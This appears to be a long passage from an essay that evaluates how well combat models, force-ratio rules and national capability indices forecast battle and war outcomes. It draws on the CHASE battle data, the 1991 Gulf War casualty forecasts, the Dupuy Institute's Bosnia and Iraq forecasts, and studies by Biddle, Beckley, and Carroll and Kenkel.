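A convincing out-of-sample test would estimate relative effectiveness from some battles between two armies and use it to predict the others. If two armies have never fought, the analyst has to estimate effectiveness another way. Hartley and colleagues tried to do so from facts about each society, including electricity production, infant mortality and the number of pigs. Industrial development fitted best, and implied that American troops were about 1.75 times as effective as Soviet ones. But their main comparison had only eight data points, two of which compared Germany with itself. With so few points and so many possible explanations, some close fits are likely to be due to chance. Hartley and colleagues presented the work only as a feasibility study.

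Lawrence also corrected the model's casualty estimates after seeing the first results, adjusting for short battles and for troops who kept fighting despite heavy losses. These corrections affected 31 of the 76 engagements. *Validating A Combat Model (Part XIII)* (Lawrence, 1997) reports that the corrected model came within five percentage points of the attacker's actual losses in almost 75% of the Second World War battles and 60% of the later ones. That is a wide margin, since a commander told to expect 7% losses could lose anywhere from 2% to 12%.

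### Does an attacker need three to one?

Many officers have relied on a simpler rule, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to succeed. The American general William DePuy called three to one "a good round figure" and cited Army war games in which defenders usually began to lose above that ratio. But war games are poor evidence for the rule because their results depend on what their designers assumed about force ratios.

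During the Cold War, analysts used the rule to judge whether Soviet forces could break through NATO's lines in Germany. John Mearsheimer and Joshua Epstein, two American political scientists, debated it in *International Security* in 1989. Mearsheimer defended it as a rough guide to particular stretches of the front. He argued that an attacker might have little advantage overall but would usually need about three times the defender's combat power where he tried to break through. Epstein thought that history did not support the rule and that a fixed ratio ignored how each side adapts during a battle. For example, a defender can retreat to limit his losses, and an attacker can slow down. Epstein proposed a model that included these choices, and later forecast casualties for the 1991 Gulf War.

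The largest body of evidence came from the US Army. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, analysed 601 battles from 1600 to 1973 that Dupuy's organisation had compiled, with troop numbers for 598 of them.

| Attacker's troops divided by defender's | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | 5 | 60% |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 45 | 47% |
| 2/3 to 1.5 | 246 | 58% |
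| 1.5 to 3 | 196 | 63% |
| More than 3 | 106 | 74% |
| All | 598 | 62% |

Helmbold and Khan concluded that attackers could win without a three-to-one advantage and lose with one. The rule predicts outcomes less accurately than always picking the attacker, which would have been right in 62% of the 598 battles. Predicting success only for attackers with more than a three-to-one advantage would have been right in 280 battles, or 47%, if a draw counts as a failed attack.

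Even someone who knew the whole table in advance would gain little from the force ratio. It would change the prediction only for attackers with one-third to two-thirds of the defender's numbers, and would prevent three errors out of 230. Forecasting the percentage in each row, instead of 62% every time, would improve the Brier score only from 0.237 to 0.232.

Troop numbers matter more than they appear to in the database, because generals choose their battles. A general with few troops is more likely to attack if he has surprise, better soldiers or, as the political scientist Stephen Biddle stresses, a better way of using them. Generals who expect to lose often don't attack, so the battles they avoid never enter the database.

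The table doesn't fully refute Mearsheimer's version of the rule either, because it counts soldiers across a whole battle, not combat power at the point of attack. But a rule about combat power at the point of attack is harder to use. In Dupuy's formula, an attacker of equal quality needs a three-to-one advantage only if the defender's position triples the defender's strength. In the invented example above, the attacker needs just over two to one. A planner would have to estimate these multipliers to know whether the rule applies, and would no longer need the rule after estimating them.

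### Numbers, leadership and hindsight

Helmbold and Khan compared six measures for predicting victory, all calculated from the two sides' troop numbers and losses. Force ratio was one of the two worst. The best measures compared the share of troops each side lost. They worked well on most battles before the Second World War but much less well on some battles of that war and later, possibly because of errors in the data.

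Hartley found a similar pattern in more than 850 battles. When a measure based on troop numbers and losses strongly favoured the attacker, the attacker won at least 90% of the time. When it favoured neither side, the attacker won 47% of the time. Hartley said that this was not a forecast, because the losses are known only after the fighting. To use the measure beforehand, military planners would have to forecast both sides' losses, and attrition equations have not done that reliably.

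Other researchers added human factors. *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees* (Coban, 2001), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, used a later version of the same database, with 658 battles up to 1982. A classification tree sorts battles through a series of questions, such as whether the attacker had more tanks, and predicts a winner at the end of each branch. Trees that used only troop numbers, weapons, posture and tactics often picked the wrong side. Adding ratings for factors such as leadership, morale, training and surprise made them much more accurate. The thesis's abstract reports a best accuracy of 79%, while its summary reports 87% for the battles of 1920–45. Always picking the attacker would have been right for 60% of the battles in the database.

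Leadership was linked especially strongly to victory. Attackers with better leadership won 92% of the time, and defenders with better leadership won 88%. When neither side had better leadership, attackers won 58%.

These figures probably exaggerate how useful leadership ratings would be before a battle. Historians gave the ratings knowing who had won, and a general who wins tends to look like the better leader. For instance, they rated Ulysses Grant the better leader at Champion's Hill and Chattanooga, both of which he won. He may well have deserved those ratings, but nobody can tell how much the results influenced them. Helmbold and Khan called such ratings "frankly judgmental". Dupuy's effectiveness value has much the same problem, because information about the outcome can enter the model as if it were a cause.

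An AI adviser trained on this database could learn that better-led armies win, but to use that before a battle, somebody would have to rate both commanders without knowing the result. The 92% figure doesn't measure how accurate those ratings would be.

The troop numbers and results also have faults. Helmbold and Khan's team recorded more than 400 problems in the original database. One entry described Russia's Brusilov offensive of 1916 as a stalemate but credited the attacker with victory. Because so many studies use versions of this database, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Statistical Analysis of Warfare* (Gondal, 2015) again found that leadership, initiative, artillery and air support mattered in conventional battles, but it largely analysed the same battles as Coban.

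Coban's most realistic test took the battles in chronological order. He built a tree from 125 consecutive battles, used it to predict the next one, then moved forward one battle and repeated the process, for 533 predictions in all. The trees failed on the battles of the Second World War, when armies introduced new weapons and tactics. The most useful first question also changed, from leadership in the early battles to initiative around the First World War, and then to tanks and air sorties. A model trained on these battles today would have the same difficulty with a war fought largely with drones, because the most recent battle in the database is from 1982.

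## How accurate were combat models when used before a real war?

The 1991 Gulf War was one of the few public tests of combat models, because many analysts published forecasts of American casualties before the fighting began. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States was leading a coalition to drive its army out. Most analysts expected the coalition to win, but they disagreed about how many Americans would die, and the question became a political problem for President George H. W. Bush.

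### The forecasts and the result

In early September 1990, *U.S. News & World Report* said the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council expected 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded. The government declined to comment. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*, press reports traced the figures to Defense Department computer models, and the public came to treat the figures as a benchmark.

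Other analysts then made their own estimates. Barry Posen, a political scientist, applied Allied loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israeli loss rates from 1967 and 1973 to a frontal attack lasting about 20 days. Joshua Epstein used his combat model, in which each side adapts during the battle. John Mearsheimer, who had argued with Epstein over the three-to-one rule, compared the quality of the two armies without using a model and predicted that the coalition would win within a week.

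| Forecast | Date | Basis | Americans killed | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported Pentagon estimate | September 1990 | Reportedly computer models | Not given | 20,000–30,000 |
| Posen | November 1990 | Loss rates in earlier wars | 1,000 in the low case | 4,000–10,000 |
| Epstein | December 1990 | Combat model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,344–16,059 |
| US Central Command's medical staff | December 1990 | Staff estimate | 7,000 | 20,000 |
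| Dupuy, for the plan he preferred | By January 1991 | Combat model | 1,154 | 5,759 |
| Mearsheimer | January 1991 | Judgement | Fewer than 1,000 | Not given |
| **Result** | January–February 1991 | | **148** | **615** |

The coalition bombed Iraq and its forces for 38 days, then attacked on the ground and routed the Iraqi army in just over four days. Combat killed 148 Americans and wounded 467. Another 235 died from accidents and other causes outside combat.

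Only Mearsheimer's forecast was right. The low ends of Posen's and Epstein's ranges were five to seven times the actual number of casualties, and the reported Pentagon estimate was more than 30 times that number. Since all the casualty estimates were too high, averaging them would not have helped much.

Posen's simple calculation did about as well as the two combat models, just as average losses have often done about as well as attrition equations.

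Mearsheimer's success is hard to judge because his prediction of fewer than 1,000 American deaths was so broad. It would have been right whether 50 or 950 Americans had died, so he took less risk than someone who named a narrow range. But he also predicted that the coalition would "clobber" the Iraqis and reach Kuwait City within a day or two of attacking, according to The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses*. He saw how much better the coalition's troops were, although he did not foresee the long air campaign.

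### Dupuy's five scenarios

Trevor Dupuy presented his forecast to a committee of the House of Representatives on 13 December 1990 and published a fuller version in a book four days before the war. He used the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, the later version of his combat model. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* lists his estimates for five possible plans. Dupuy thought the estimates would probably be accurate to within 50%.

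| Plan | Americans killed | Killed and wounded | Range with the 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air campaign alone | 190–315 | 380–630 | Not given |
| Frontal assault on Kuwait | 1,858–2,068 | 10,190–11,290 | 5,335–16,645 |
| Encirclement from two sides | 1,454–1,664 | 7,763–8,863 | 4,122–12,995 |
| Encirclement with airborne troops as well | 1,319–1,529 | 6,853–8,053 | 3,717–11,790 |
| Longer air campaign and border raids, then a ground attack | 564–1,339 | 2,422–6,809 | 1,451–10,479 |

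The 615 actual casualties were less than half the lowest estimate for any plan that included a ground attack. They were within the range for an air campaign alone, but the coalition also attacked on the ground, so that estimate was not for the plan it carried out, and even that estimate was too high for deaths.

Dupuy nevertheless claimed success. During the ground war, The Seattle Times quoted him as saying, "Fortunately, everything's turning out exactly as I said it would." In *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (1991), he wrote that nobody else had come as close. In *I like to claim that we are three-for-three in our predictions…* (2021), the Dupuy Institute still counted the forecast among three that were "fundamentally correct". The institute acknowledges in another article, *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast*, that the casualty estimates were too high.

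The claim rests mainly on a comparison with official estimates. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, US Army officer Anderson (2020) judges Dupuy far more accurate than the Third Army, the headquarters in charge of American ground forces. The Third Army had planned for 20,000 casualties in the first five days of ground fighting.

Dupuy's estimate was closer than the Pentagon's, but he made the difference look larger than it was. In his review he compared his estimate with a newspaper columnist's report that the Pentagon expected 20,000 to 30,000 *killed*. The original report had given that range for dead and wounded together. Dupuy's own figure for dead and wounded was 5,759, well below the Pentagon's but still more than nine times the actual number.

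It is also unclear which of Dupuy's forecasts to judge. Anderson says Dupuy's refined forecast was 3,337 casualties, and that Dupuy told Congress there would be no more than 2,000. Neither figure matches the 5,759 in Dupuy's own review. A forecaster who publishes estimates for several plans should say beforehand which estimate to judge, or people can choose the most flattering one afterwards.

Dupuy was more accurate about the length of the war. He expected it to last 30 to 42 days, and it lasted about six weeks. His estimate was close partly because he underestimated the length of the air campaign and overestimated the length of the ground war, which he had expected to last 10 to 14 days.

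He deserves credit for other parts of the forecast. He recommended a wide sweep through the desert west of Kuwait, much like the one the coalition carried out, and he wrote that air power alone might destroy the Iraqi army's ability to fight. After the bombing started but before the ground attack, he said publicly that his casualty estimates were probably too high.

### Why the estimates were too high

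Dupuy had assumed that the coalition would be slightly outnumbered, with 435,000 troops against 480,000 Iraqis. A later US Air Force survey found fewer Iraqis in and near Kuwait in January 1991, at most 336,000, because many units were short of men and many soldiers were on leave. According to the Dupuy Institute, a further 25–30% deserted during the air campaign, and bombing killed or wounded about 10%. That left 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis to face about 540,000 coalition troops, which gave the coalition an advantage of about two and a half to one.

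Mueller (1995) argues in *The Perfect Enemy* that most of the Iraqi deserters had left before the war by going home on leave and not returning. American analysts had trouble counting the troops who remained because the US government, for fear of starting the war too soon, had banned reconnaissance flights over Iraq and occupied Kuwait. Intelligence officers also preferred overestimating Iraqi strength to underestimating it, and Saddam Hussein probably exaggerated it to deter an attack. All three factors pushed the estimates up. Even after the war, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, continued to say that the Iraqis had outnumbered his forces.

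Dupuy also overestimated the Iraqi troops. He had estimated from the 1973 Arab–Israeli War that Israeli troops were 3.43 times as effective as Iraqi ones. He then assumed the Iraqis had improved after their eight-year war with Iran, so he gave American troops a basic advantage of only about two to one before counting air power. The 1973 figure would probably have been more accurate than the adjusted one.

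After the war, Dupuy went back to his 1973 value for the Iraqis and changed the model's inputs for surprise and the air campaign. The model then gave 79 killed and 417 wounded for the ground war, close to his count of 95 and 368. But this was a retrodiction, because he had changed the three inputs after seeing the result, and nobody knew the right values before the war.

Army planners often used casualty tables that did not account for the enemy's quality. One table, which Anderson reproduces from a manual, gives a division attacking a fortified zone losses of 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each day after that. A division of 15,000 would therefore have 945 casualties on the first day, whether the defenders were experienced soldiers or unwilling conscripts. The manual was based mainly on the First World War and the Korean War.

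Schwarzkopf also ran a computer war game daily, and had run it hundreds of times by January 1991. Repeated runs can show how much the result depends on chance, but they do not correct a wrong assumption that every run shares, for example about the number of Iraqi soldiers or their willingness to fight.

Some official estimates were probably never meant as best guesses. Medical planners would rather have too many hospital beds than too few, so they have good reason to plan for heavy losses. The estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps and a Marine force. Partly because of concern about casualties, the government instead chose a flanking attack with two Army corps and more Marines, so the actual casualties probably can't be used to check that estimate.

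But the later official estimates hardly improved. In December, after the change of plan, Central Command's medical staff still expected 20,000 casualties. In mid-February, after weeks of bombing, the Army's personnel command forecast 20,000 in the first five days of combat.

Overestimating the enemy had harmful consequences. The Army Reserve called up all or part of 24 hospitals to provide 10,000 beds, and by June 1991 the Army and Navy had cancelled $323 million of contracts for supplies, equipment and fuel. Mueller argues that the overestimate also led the coalition to delay its ground attack and bomb more than it needed to. The targets included Iraq's electrical system, and he says its destruction contributed to civilian deaths after the war.

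### Could any result have refuted Epstein's model?

Epstein denied that the result counted against his model. He told reporters that the Iraqis had not resisted. "My model is a model of war," he said, so it did not apply without one. The Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* reports the same defence.

This defense has some merit, because many useful forecasts are conditional, and an estimate of losses against an army that fights isn't wrong just because the army runs away. But Epstein made the condition explicit only after the war. If the model doesn't apply when resistance is low, any result below his range can be explained by saying that the enemy didn't really fight. Even a result above the range might not have refuted the model, since he could have blamed unexpectedly fierce resistance.

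Epstein could have avoided this problem by saying in advance what would count as resistance and how likely it was. For example, he could have given a 60% chance that most Iraqi divisions would hold their positions, with 1,049 to 4,136 American deaths if they did, and a separate estimate if they did not. Analysts could then have scored both the probability and the estimate that applied. Presidents also need a forecast that covers both cases, because they have to decide whether to go to war without knowing whether the enemy will fight.

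It is not clear that the Iraqis failed to resist. But Mueller, who largely agrees with Epstein, concludes that most Iraqi troops had little intention of fighting and that their morale had broken before the bombing began. He had not expected this. In January 1991 he warned that the Iraqis might hold out house to house in Kuwait City.

Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, reports that American troops repeatedly attacked prepared positions, and that the Iraqis destroyed four of the most advanced American tanks in the battle of Wadi al-Batin. He thinks American losses stayed low because skilled troops used new technology to exploit Iraqi mistakes, and that neither skill nor technology would have been enough alone. When he removed the technology in a computer simulation, American losses rose about tenfold.

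Daryl Press, another political scientist, argued that either skill or technology would have been enough. Biddle replied that this explained why the war was one-sided, which was no surprise, but not why the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. Biddle's evidence depends partly on a combat model, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the forecasts. If he is right, though, earlier wars could not have shown how low losses would be, because no earlier army had combined that skill with that technology.

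### Forecasts made to win an argument

Some forecasters were not trying to be accurate. Edward Luttwak, a defence consultant, told the Senate in November 1990 that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. When this proved wrong, he told reporters that he had never intended to give his real forecast. He had wanted the military to rely on air power instead of a ground attack. According to the Seattle Times, he explained that advocates offer a forecast only when it helps their case.

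Luttwak's number was not what he believed, so it is useless as evidence of how well experts can foresee losses. Such forecasts are also hard to use, because a senator who heard him testify could not tell that he was arguing for a policy rather than giving his best estimate. A scoring rule that rewards honesty, such as the Brier score, only helps if the forecaster cares more about the score than about winning the argument.

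Luttwak was unusual in admitting this, but others also had reasons to lean one way. The Center for Defense Information, a group critical of the Pentagon that opposed the war, predicted that a drive to Baghdad would leave 10,000 Americans dead and 35,000 wounded. The coalition never attempted that drive, so the forecast was never really tested, but the group's associate director said, "We're happy we were wrong." Dupuy had an interest too, because an accurate forecast would help sell his book and his combat model.

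### Bosnia, 1995

In November 1995 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the Dupuy Institute how many Americans might die if 20,000 troops joined a year-long peacekeeping mission in Bosnia. An Army research office had already told them that no method existed for such an estimate.

The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting U.S. Casualties in Bosnia* describes two ways the institute estimated American deaths. In one, analysts listed possible threats, including accidents, and used the combat model along with estimates of how often each event would happen and how deadly it would be. In the other, they calculated death rates from 90 past operations, including all 38 United Nations peacekeeping missions until then. The two methods gave overlapping results. The institute gave a 50% chance of fewer than 17 American deaths and a 90% chance of fewer than 25. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs took the estimate to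 the meeting where President Clinton decided to send the troops.

The mission had six American casualties from all causes and no combat deaths. This forecast was much better than the one for the Gulf War, because its two statements gave probabilities for clearly defined outcomes and the result was consistent with both. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01.

The forecast was less accurate about combat. Of the 17 deaths, 12 were in combat and 5 had other causes, so the institute was roughly right about accidents but expected fighting that did not happen. Like Mearsheimer, it also set only upper limits, so a result of zero would have fitted the forecast as well as a result of 16.

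### The invasion of Iraq and the insurgency

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Michael O'Hanlon, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, estimated that the war would kill between 100 and 5,000 Americans. He expected most of the fighting to be in cities, so he thought the 1991 Gulf War was a poor guide. Brookings' *Counting Casualties* explains that he scaled up two smaller operations instead. The 1989 American invasion of Panama, scaled to the size of Iraq's armed forces, gave about 2,000 American deaths, or about a quarter as many if only Iraq's elite troops fought hard. The 1993 battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, gave American losses of 1,000 or more in the first assault on Baghdad alone.

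Time magazine later counted 109 American combat deaths before Baghdad fell. That is just inside O'Hanlon's range, but the range was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong. He had begun by noting that many Americans who would support a war that killed 250 Americans might feel differently about one that killed 2,500. Both numbers were inside his range, so his forecast could not help those people decide. He was probably right that the evidence did not justify a narrower range.

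His forecast covered the invasion but not the longer war that followed. By August 2004, insurgents had killed several times as many Americans as the Iraqi army had, and the US Army hired the Dupuy Institute to estimate how long the fighting would last and how many Americans would die in it.

The institute relied more on comparison with past conflicts than on its combat model. It collected data on 28 conflicts since the Second World War in which a developed country sent troops to a developing one to support or set up a government and faced guerrillas for more than a year. It compared Iraq with them on ten factors, including population, the length of the borders and the size of the insurgency. Iraq was in the worst category on nine of the ten. In a forecast completed in January 2005, the institute expected the war to last about ten years and kill 5,000 to 10,000 Americans, or possibly more.

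American troops left in December 2011, after 8.7 years. By then 4,485 had died, about 10% below the bottom of the Dupuy Institute's forecast range, according to its *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016). The institute was far closer than the head of a military research organisation, who had told it that its estimate was too high and that the Americans would leave within a couple of years with fewer than 2,000 dead.

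The institute's forecast succeeded mostly because it got the war's length roughly right. When the institute made the forecast, 1,335 Americans had died in 21 months, or about 64 a month. At that rate, a ten-year war would kill about 7,600, close to the middle of the institute's range, so anyone who expected a war that long could have reached a similar number by multiplying. The length was harder to predict, and the 28 earlier conflicts seem to have been a good guide to it.

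In 1996 the political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam published a statistical model of how long wars last, based on past wars. In *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009), they corrected mistakes in the accuracy they had originally reported. The model still had significantly less error than a naive one, but the mistakes went uncorrected for 13 years, which is a good reason to check a model's reported accuracy before relying on it.

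Iraq shows that forecasts of a war's duration are also difficult because it can be unclear when a war ends. In 2016, more than four years after American troops had left, the institute described the conflict as ongoing. A forecast of "about ten years" is nearly right if the war ended when the Americans left, but too short if it continued.

### How much do three successes prove?

The Dupuy Institute counts the Gulf War, Bosnia and the Iraq insurgency as three correct forecasts out of three. In *Predictions* (2017), its director, Christopher Lawrence, considered how impressive that is. It depends on how hard the forecasts were:

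| Chance of getting each forecast right | Chance of getting three out of three |
|---|---|
| One in three | 4% |
| One in two | 12.5% |
| Two in three | 30% |

Lawrence accepted that nobody knows how hard the forecasts were, because only the Gulf War had several public forecasts to compare.

Three successes would be weak evidence of accuracy even if all three were clear. A method that is right 90% of the time would get three in a row about 73% of the time, compared with about 30% for a method that is right two-thirds of the time.

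The institute's record also depends on what counts as correct, which it did not define in advance. If a forecast is correct only when the number of casualties or deaths falls within the stated range, Bosnia was a success, Iraq was a narrow miss and the Gulf War was a clear miss. One success in three is still weak evidence against the institute, because a method that is right two-thirds of the time would get at most one of three forecasts right about a quarter of the time.

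The three forecasts also tested different methods. The institute based its Iraq forecast on past conflicts, and its Bosnia forecast on a mixture of past operations and its combat model. Only the Gulf War forecast depended mainly on the combat model, and it was the least accurate of the three.

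## Do measures of national power show which state will win?

Models of single battles need details that few people have before a war, such as which units will meet and on what ground. Political scientists who study whole wars usually start with things that are easier to look up, such as how many people, factories and soldiers each state has. The Correlates of War project, an academic effort to collect data on war, developed their standard measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, in the 1960s and early 1970s.

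### How the index works

The index combines six figures for each state: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains the calculation. For each year, researchers add up the world total for each of the six, work out each state's share of it, and average the six shares. In the project's example, a state has between 1% and 7.6% of the world total on each component:

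(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.076) / 6 = 0.031

This state has 3.1% of the world's material capabilities. To compare two states, researchers calculate the capability ratio, which is one state's share of the pair's combined score:

Capability ratio of A = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

A ratio of 0.5 means that the two are equal, and the simplest forecast is that the state above 0.5 will win.

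In 2007 China's score was 0.199 and the United States' was 0.142, so China's ratio was 0.199 / (0.199 + 0.142), or 0.58. By this measure China was already stronger because of its huge population and steel industry, even though the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces. Japan, at 0.043, also scored slightly higher than Russia, at 0.039. The index doesn't count nuclear weapons, of which Russia had thousands and Japan had none.

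Russia lost the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 even though its score on the index was 0.11, more than double Japan's (Steinback and Childs, *The Deficiency of Disparity*, 2023). Most of Russia's army was in Europe, at the far end of a single-track railway across Siberia, while Japan was fighting close to home. The index doesn't account for where soldiers are, so a Russian soldier in Warsaw counts the same as one in Manchuria.

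Steinback and Childs also cite the recent wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine as cases in which raw power was a misleading guide to the outcome. They chose all three cases because the weaker side won or held out, so the cases show how the index can fail but not how often.

According to its documentation, the project's aim was to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, not to build the best predictor of success in war. It left out geography because location matters differently for each pair of states. It also left out the competence of governments and security officials, because that affects how well a state uses its resources, not how many it has. These omissions make sense for an index of resources, but they are serious when somebody uses the index to predict who will win a war.

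Some of the data are also weak. The personnel figures exclude reserves, so a country that relies on reservists, such as Israel, would look weaker than it is. When a figure is missing, the project averages the others, and about 17% of the scores use fewer than six components. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the current edition, covers 1816 to 2022 and lists past corrections. One fixed a typing error that had given Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million, which cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

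### Biddle's coin flip

The best-known criticism of the standard measures of capability comes from Stephen Biddle, who wrote in his 2004 book *Military Power* that they predict real military outcomes no better than a coin flip. Other scholars have found that the materially weaker side won about half of all modern wars.

Using the capability ratio as a probability would be less accurate than always giving each side a 50% chance. Suppose the stronger side has two-thirds of the combined power in every war but wins only half of them. A forecaster who gives it a 67% chance each time gets a Brier score of 0.28, while one who says 50% every time gets 0.25 (lower is better).

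The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks this result is less damaging than it looks. States seldom fight when one of them is obviously going to lose, so the wars that happen are unusually even. A weaker state can also win because it cares more about the outcome and is willing to fight for longer. Biddle accepts that military power alone does not decide wars, and his own theory covers only the fight for territory in conventional land warfare. But Beckley's defence doesn't help a government deciding whether to fight, because if one-sided disputes rarely become wars, the index is least informative in the cases where the government most needs a forecast.

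The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises how Biddle sorted earlier explanations of victory. Some scholars credit greater numbers, some better technology, and some force employment, his term for how an army uses the troops and weapons it has. Biddle thought force employment mattered most.

Biddle argues that by 1914 guns had become so deadly that soldiers who advanced in the open, in large groups, were likely to die. Armies learned to reduce their exposure. Small units spread out, move from cover to cover and make their own decisions, while other troops fire at the defenders to make them take cover. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together so that each protects the others. Commanders arrange their defences in depth, keep reserves behind the front and concentrate their forces only at chosen points. Biddle calls this combination the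 modern system.

An army that masters the modern system is much less vulnerable, even to new weapons, while one that doesn't is exposed to their full effect, which grows as weapons improve. Biddle therefore expects better technology to produce lopsided results against badly handled armies but to make much less difference when both sides are skilled. A large force also needs skill to benefit from its size, because it loses that advantage if its troops are killed on the way to their objective. On this view, an analyst who counts equipment will overrate an army like Iraq's in 1991 and underrate one like North Vietnam's between 1965 and 1972.

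Force employment is hard to measure before a war. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, note that the standard datasets don't include it. The political scientist Allan Stam had classified states' strategies as manoeuvre, attrition or punishment, but his ratings were subjective and did not cover individual battles. Foreign analysts can read an army's manuals and watch its exercises, but neither shows whether a lieutenant under fire will change the plan on his own authority when his radio fails. If analysts wait until the war has started, they are likely to credit the winning side with better tactics, just as historians may rate winning generals as better leaders.

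### Getting more out of the same six numbers

Carroll and Kenkel asked whether the problem was the data or the way the index combines them. They looked at militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these never become wars, and many end without a clear winner. A useful forecast therefore has to allow for a stalemate as well as a victory for either side, which picking the stronger state can't do.

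The index gives each component the same weight in every period. Carroll and Kenkel instead trained a group of machine learning models on the disputes, with each country's components as separate predictors. The models learned which components, and which combinations of them, went with success. Their combined predictions form the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which estimates the chance that one state would win a dispute with another.

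The new score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio, using the same data. So the six figures contain useful information that a simple average loses. That is plausible, since a large steel industry mattered more in a war in 1916 than it would today.

But ten times a very small improvement may still be modest. If the capability ratio removed 1% of a naive forecaster's error, a score ten times as good would remove only 10%. The score is also based on disputes in general. A state may back down because the issue isn't worth a war, and that outcome is little evidence of how its army would have fought. The score may therefore not be as accurate at predicting whether a government would win an invasion.

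The choice of measure can still change a study's conclusions. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study of power and conflict using their score instead of the capability ratio, and they got a different result.

### Subtracting the costs of a large, poor population

Beckley's 2018 article *The Power of Nations* proposed a different correction. A state has to feed, police and govern its people before it can spend anything on a war, so an index that counts every extra person as an advantage overrates poor countries with large populations. Beckley wanted to measure what is left after those costs. Nobody has good figures for the costs over two centuries, so he approximated the remainder by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person.

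Take an invented pair of countries:

| | Population | GDP per person | GDP | GDP × GDP per person, as a share of the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 400 million | $1,000 | $400 billion | 14% |
| Country B | 40 million | $8,000 | $320 billion | 86% |

Country A is stronger by GDP alone, with 56% of the pair's total, but country B is more than six times as powerful by Beckley's measure. China likewise had a larger economy than Britain in the nineteenth century but lost both Opium Wars.

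Beckley reported that his measure predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than measures of total resources did. The measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so if two countries have equal GDPs and one has half as many people, the less populous one counts as exactly twice as powerful. That factor of two is fairly arbitrary. The measure also gives the wrong answer for the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the much richer side gave up.

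Mark Souva, another political scientist, built a measure from the armaments that states possess. Armaments reflect what armies fight with more directly than steel production or city populations do, and counting them avoids the assumption that a state will have time to turn its whole economy over to war. Steinback and Childs criticise the older measures for making that assumption, since some recent wars ended within weeks. But a count of weapons doesn't measure how well troops will use them. Iraq had one of the world's largest tank forces in 1990 and still lost the Gulf War the next year.

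### Schooling, coups and culture

Biddle and Long tried to explain why some armies get more out of their weapons than others. They started with 381 battles since 1900 from a version of the database that Dupuy's organisation had compiled, but missing data left only 223 for the main analysis. For each battle, they divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's. They then tested how much of the variation in this ratio different sets of factors could explain.

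| Factors in the model | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Numbers, weapons and democracy | 4% |
| Numbers, weapons, democracy, schooling, coups and culture | 42% |
| Numbers, weapons, democracy, schooling and coups | 8% |

Having more troops than the enemy made no statistically significant difference in any of the three models. In the fullest model, attackers did better if their population had more schooling than the defender's, and worse if their country had had more coups than the defender's in the five years before the war. Democracies seemed to fight better in the simplest model, but that advantage disappeared once Biddle and Long accounted for the other factors.

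Most of the improvement from 4% to 42% came from culture, which Biddle and Long measured very roughly, by each state's main religion. Of the two most important categories, one covered only American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and the other covered only Israel's battles against Arab forces. The culture variable therefore in effect recorded that Israel fought better than its neighbours and that the United States inflicted heavy losses on two Asian opponents. Biddle and Long acknowledge that something other than culture may explain this. The variable has the same weakness as Dupuy's combat effectiveness value, and an analyst in 1947 could not have used it to predict Israel's first war.

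The finding about numbers is also weaker than it seems. Biddle and Long removed duplicate entries, which had made up about 11% of the twentieth-century data, then checked 33 figures against official histories and found six wrong by at least 20%. They argue, reasonably, that random errors don't create false relationships but do make real ones harder to detect, so the errors could be hiding a real effect of numbers.

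Beckley's more basic objection is that the loss ratio measures how well each soldier fights, and there is no reason to expect a bigger army to have better soldiers. An army can lose more soldiers than its enemy and still win because it has more soldiers to draw on, as the Soviet Union did against Germany.

Beckley himself attributes the quality of armies to economic development. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the richer side consistently outfought the poorer one, soldier for soldier. Once he took development into account, schooling and culture no longer made a significant difference. Schooling may still help an army, though. Rich countries usually have better schools and fewer coups as well as better equipment, and it's hard to separate these effects using a few hundred battles, many of them between the same few armies.

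The evidence on civil-military relations is more useful for forecasting. A ruler who fears a coup may promote officers for loyalty instead of ability, purge the capable ones, split the chain of command and stop units from talking to each other. This is known as coup-proofing, and it protects the ruler but makes it hard for the army to fight. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* found that states that did this, or whose armies had a significant role in internal affairs, were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after accounting for material capabilities and type of government.

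Foreign analysts can see many of these signs before a war starts. They can often find out who commands a brigade, how he got the job and how many of his predecessors went to prison, even though they can't observe how the brigade will behave under fire. Showing how much this information improves a forecast would still require an out-of-sample test.

### Where the studies agree

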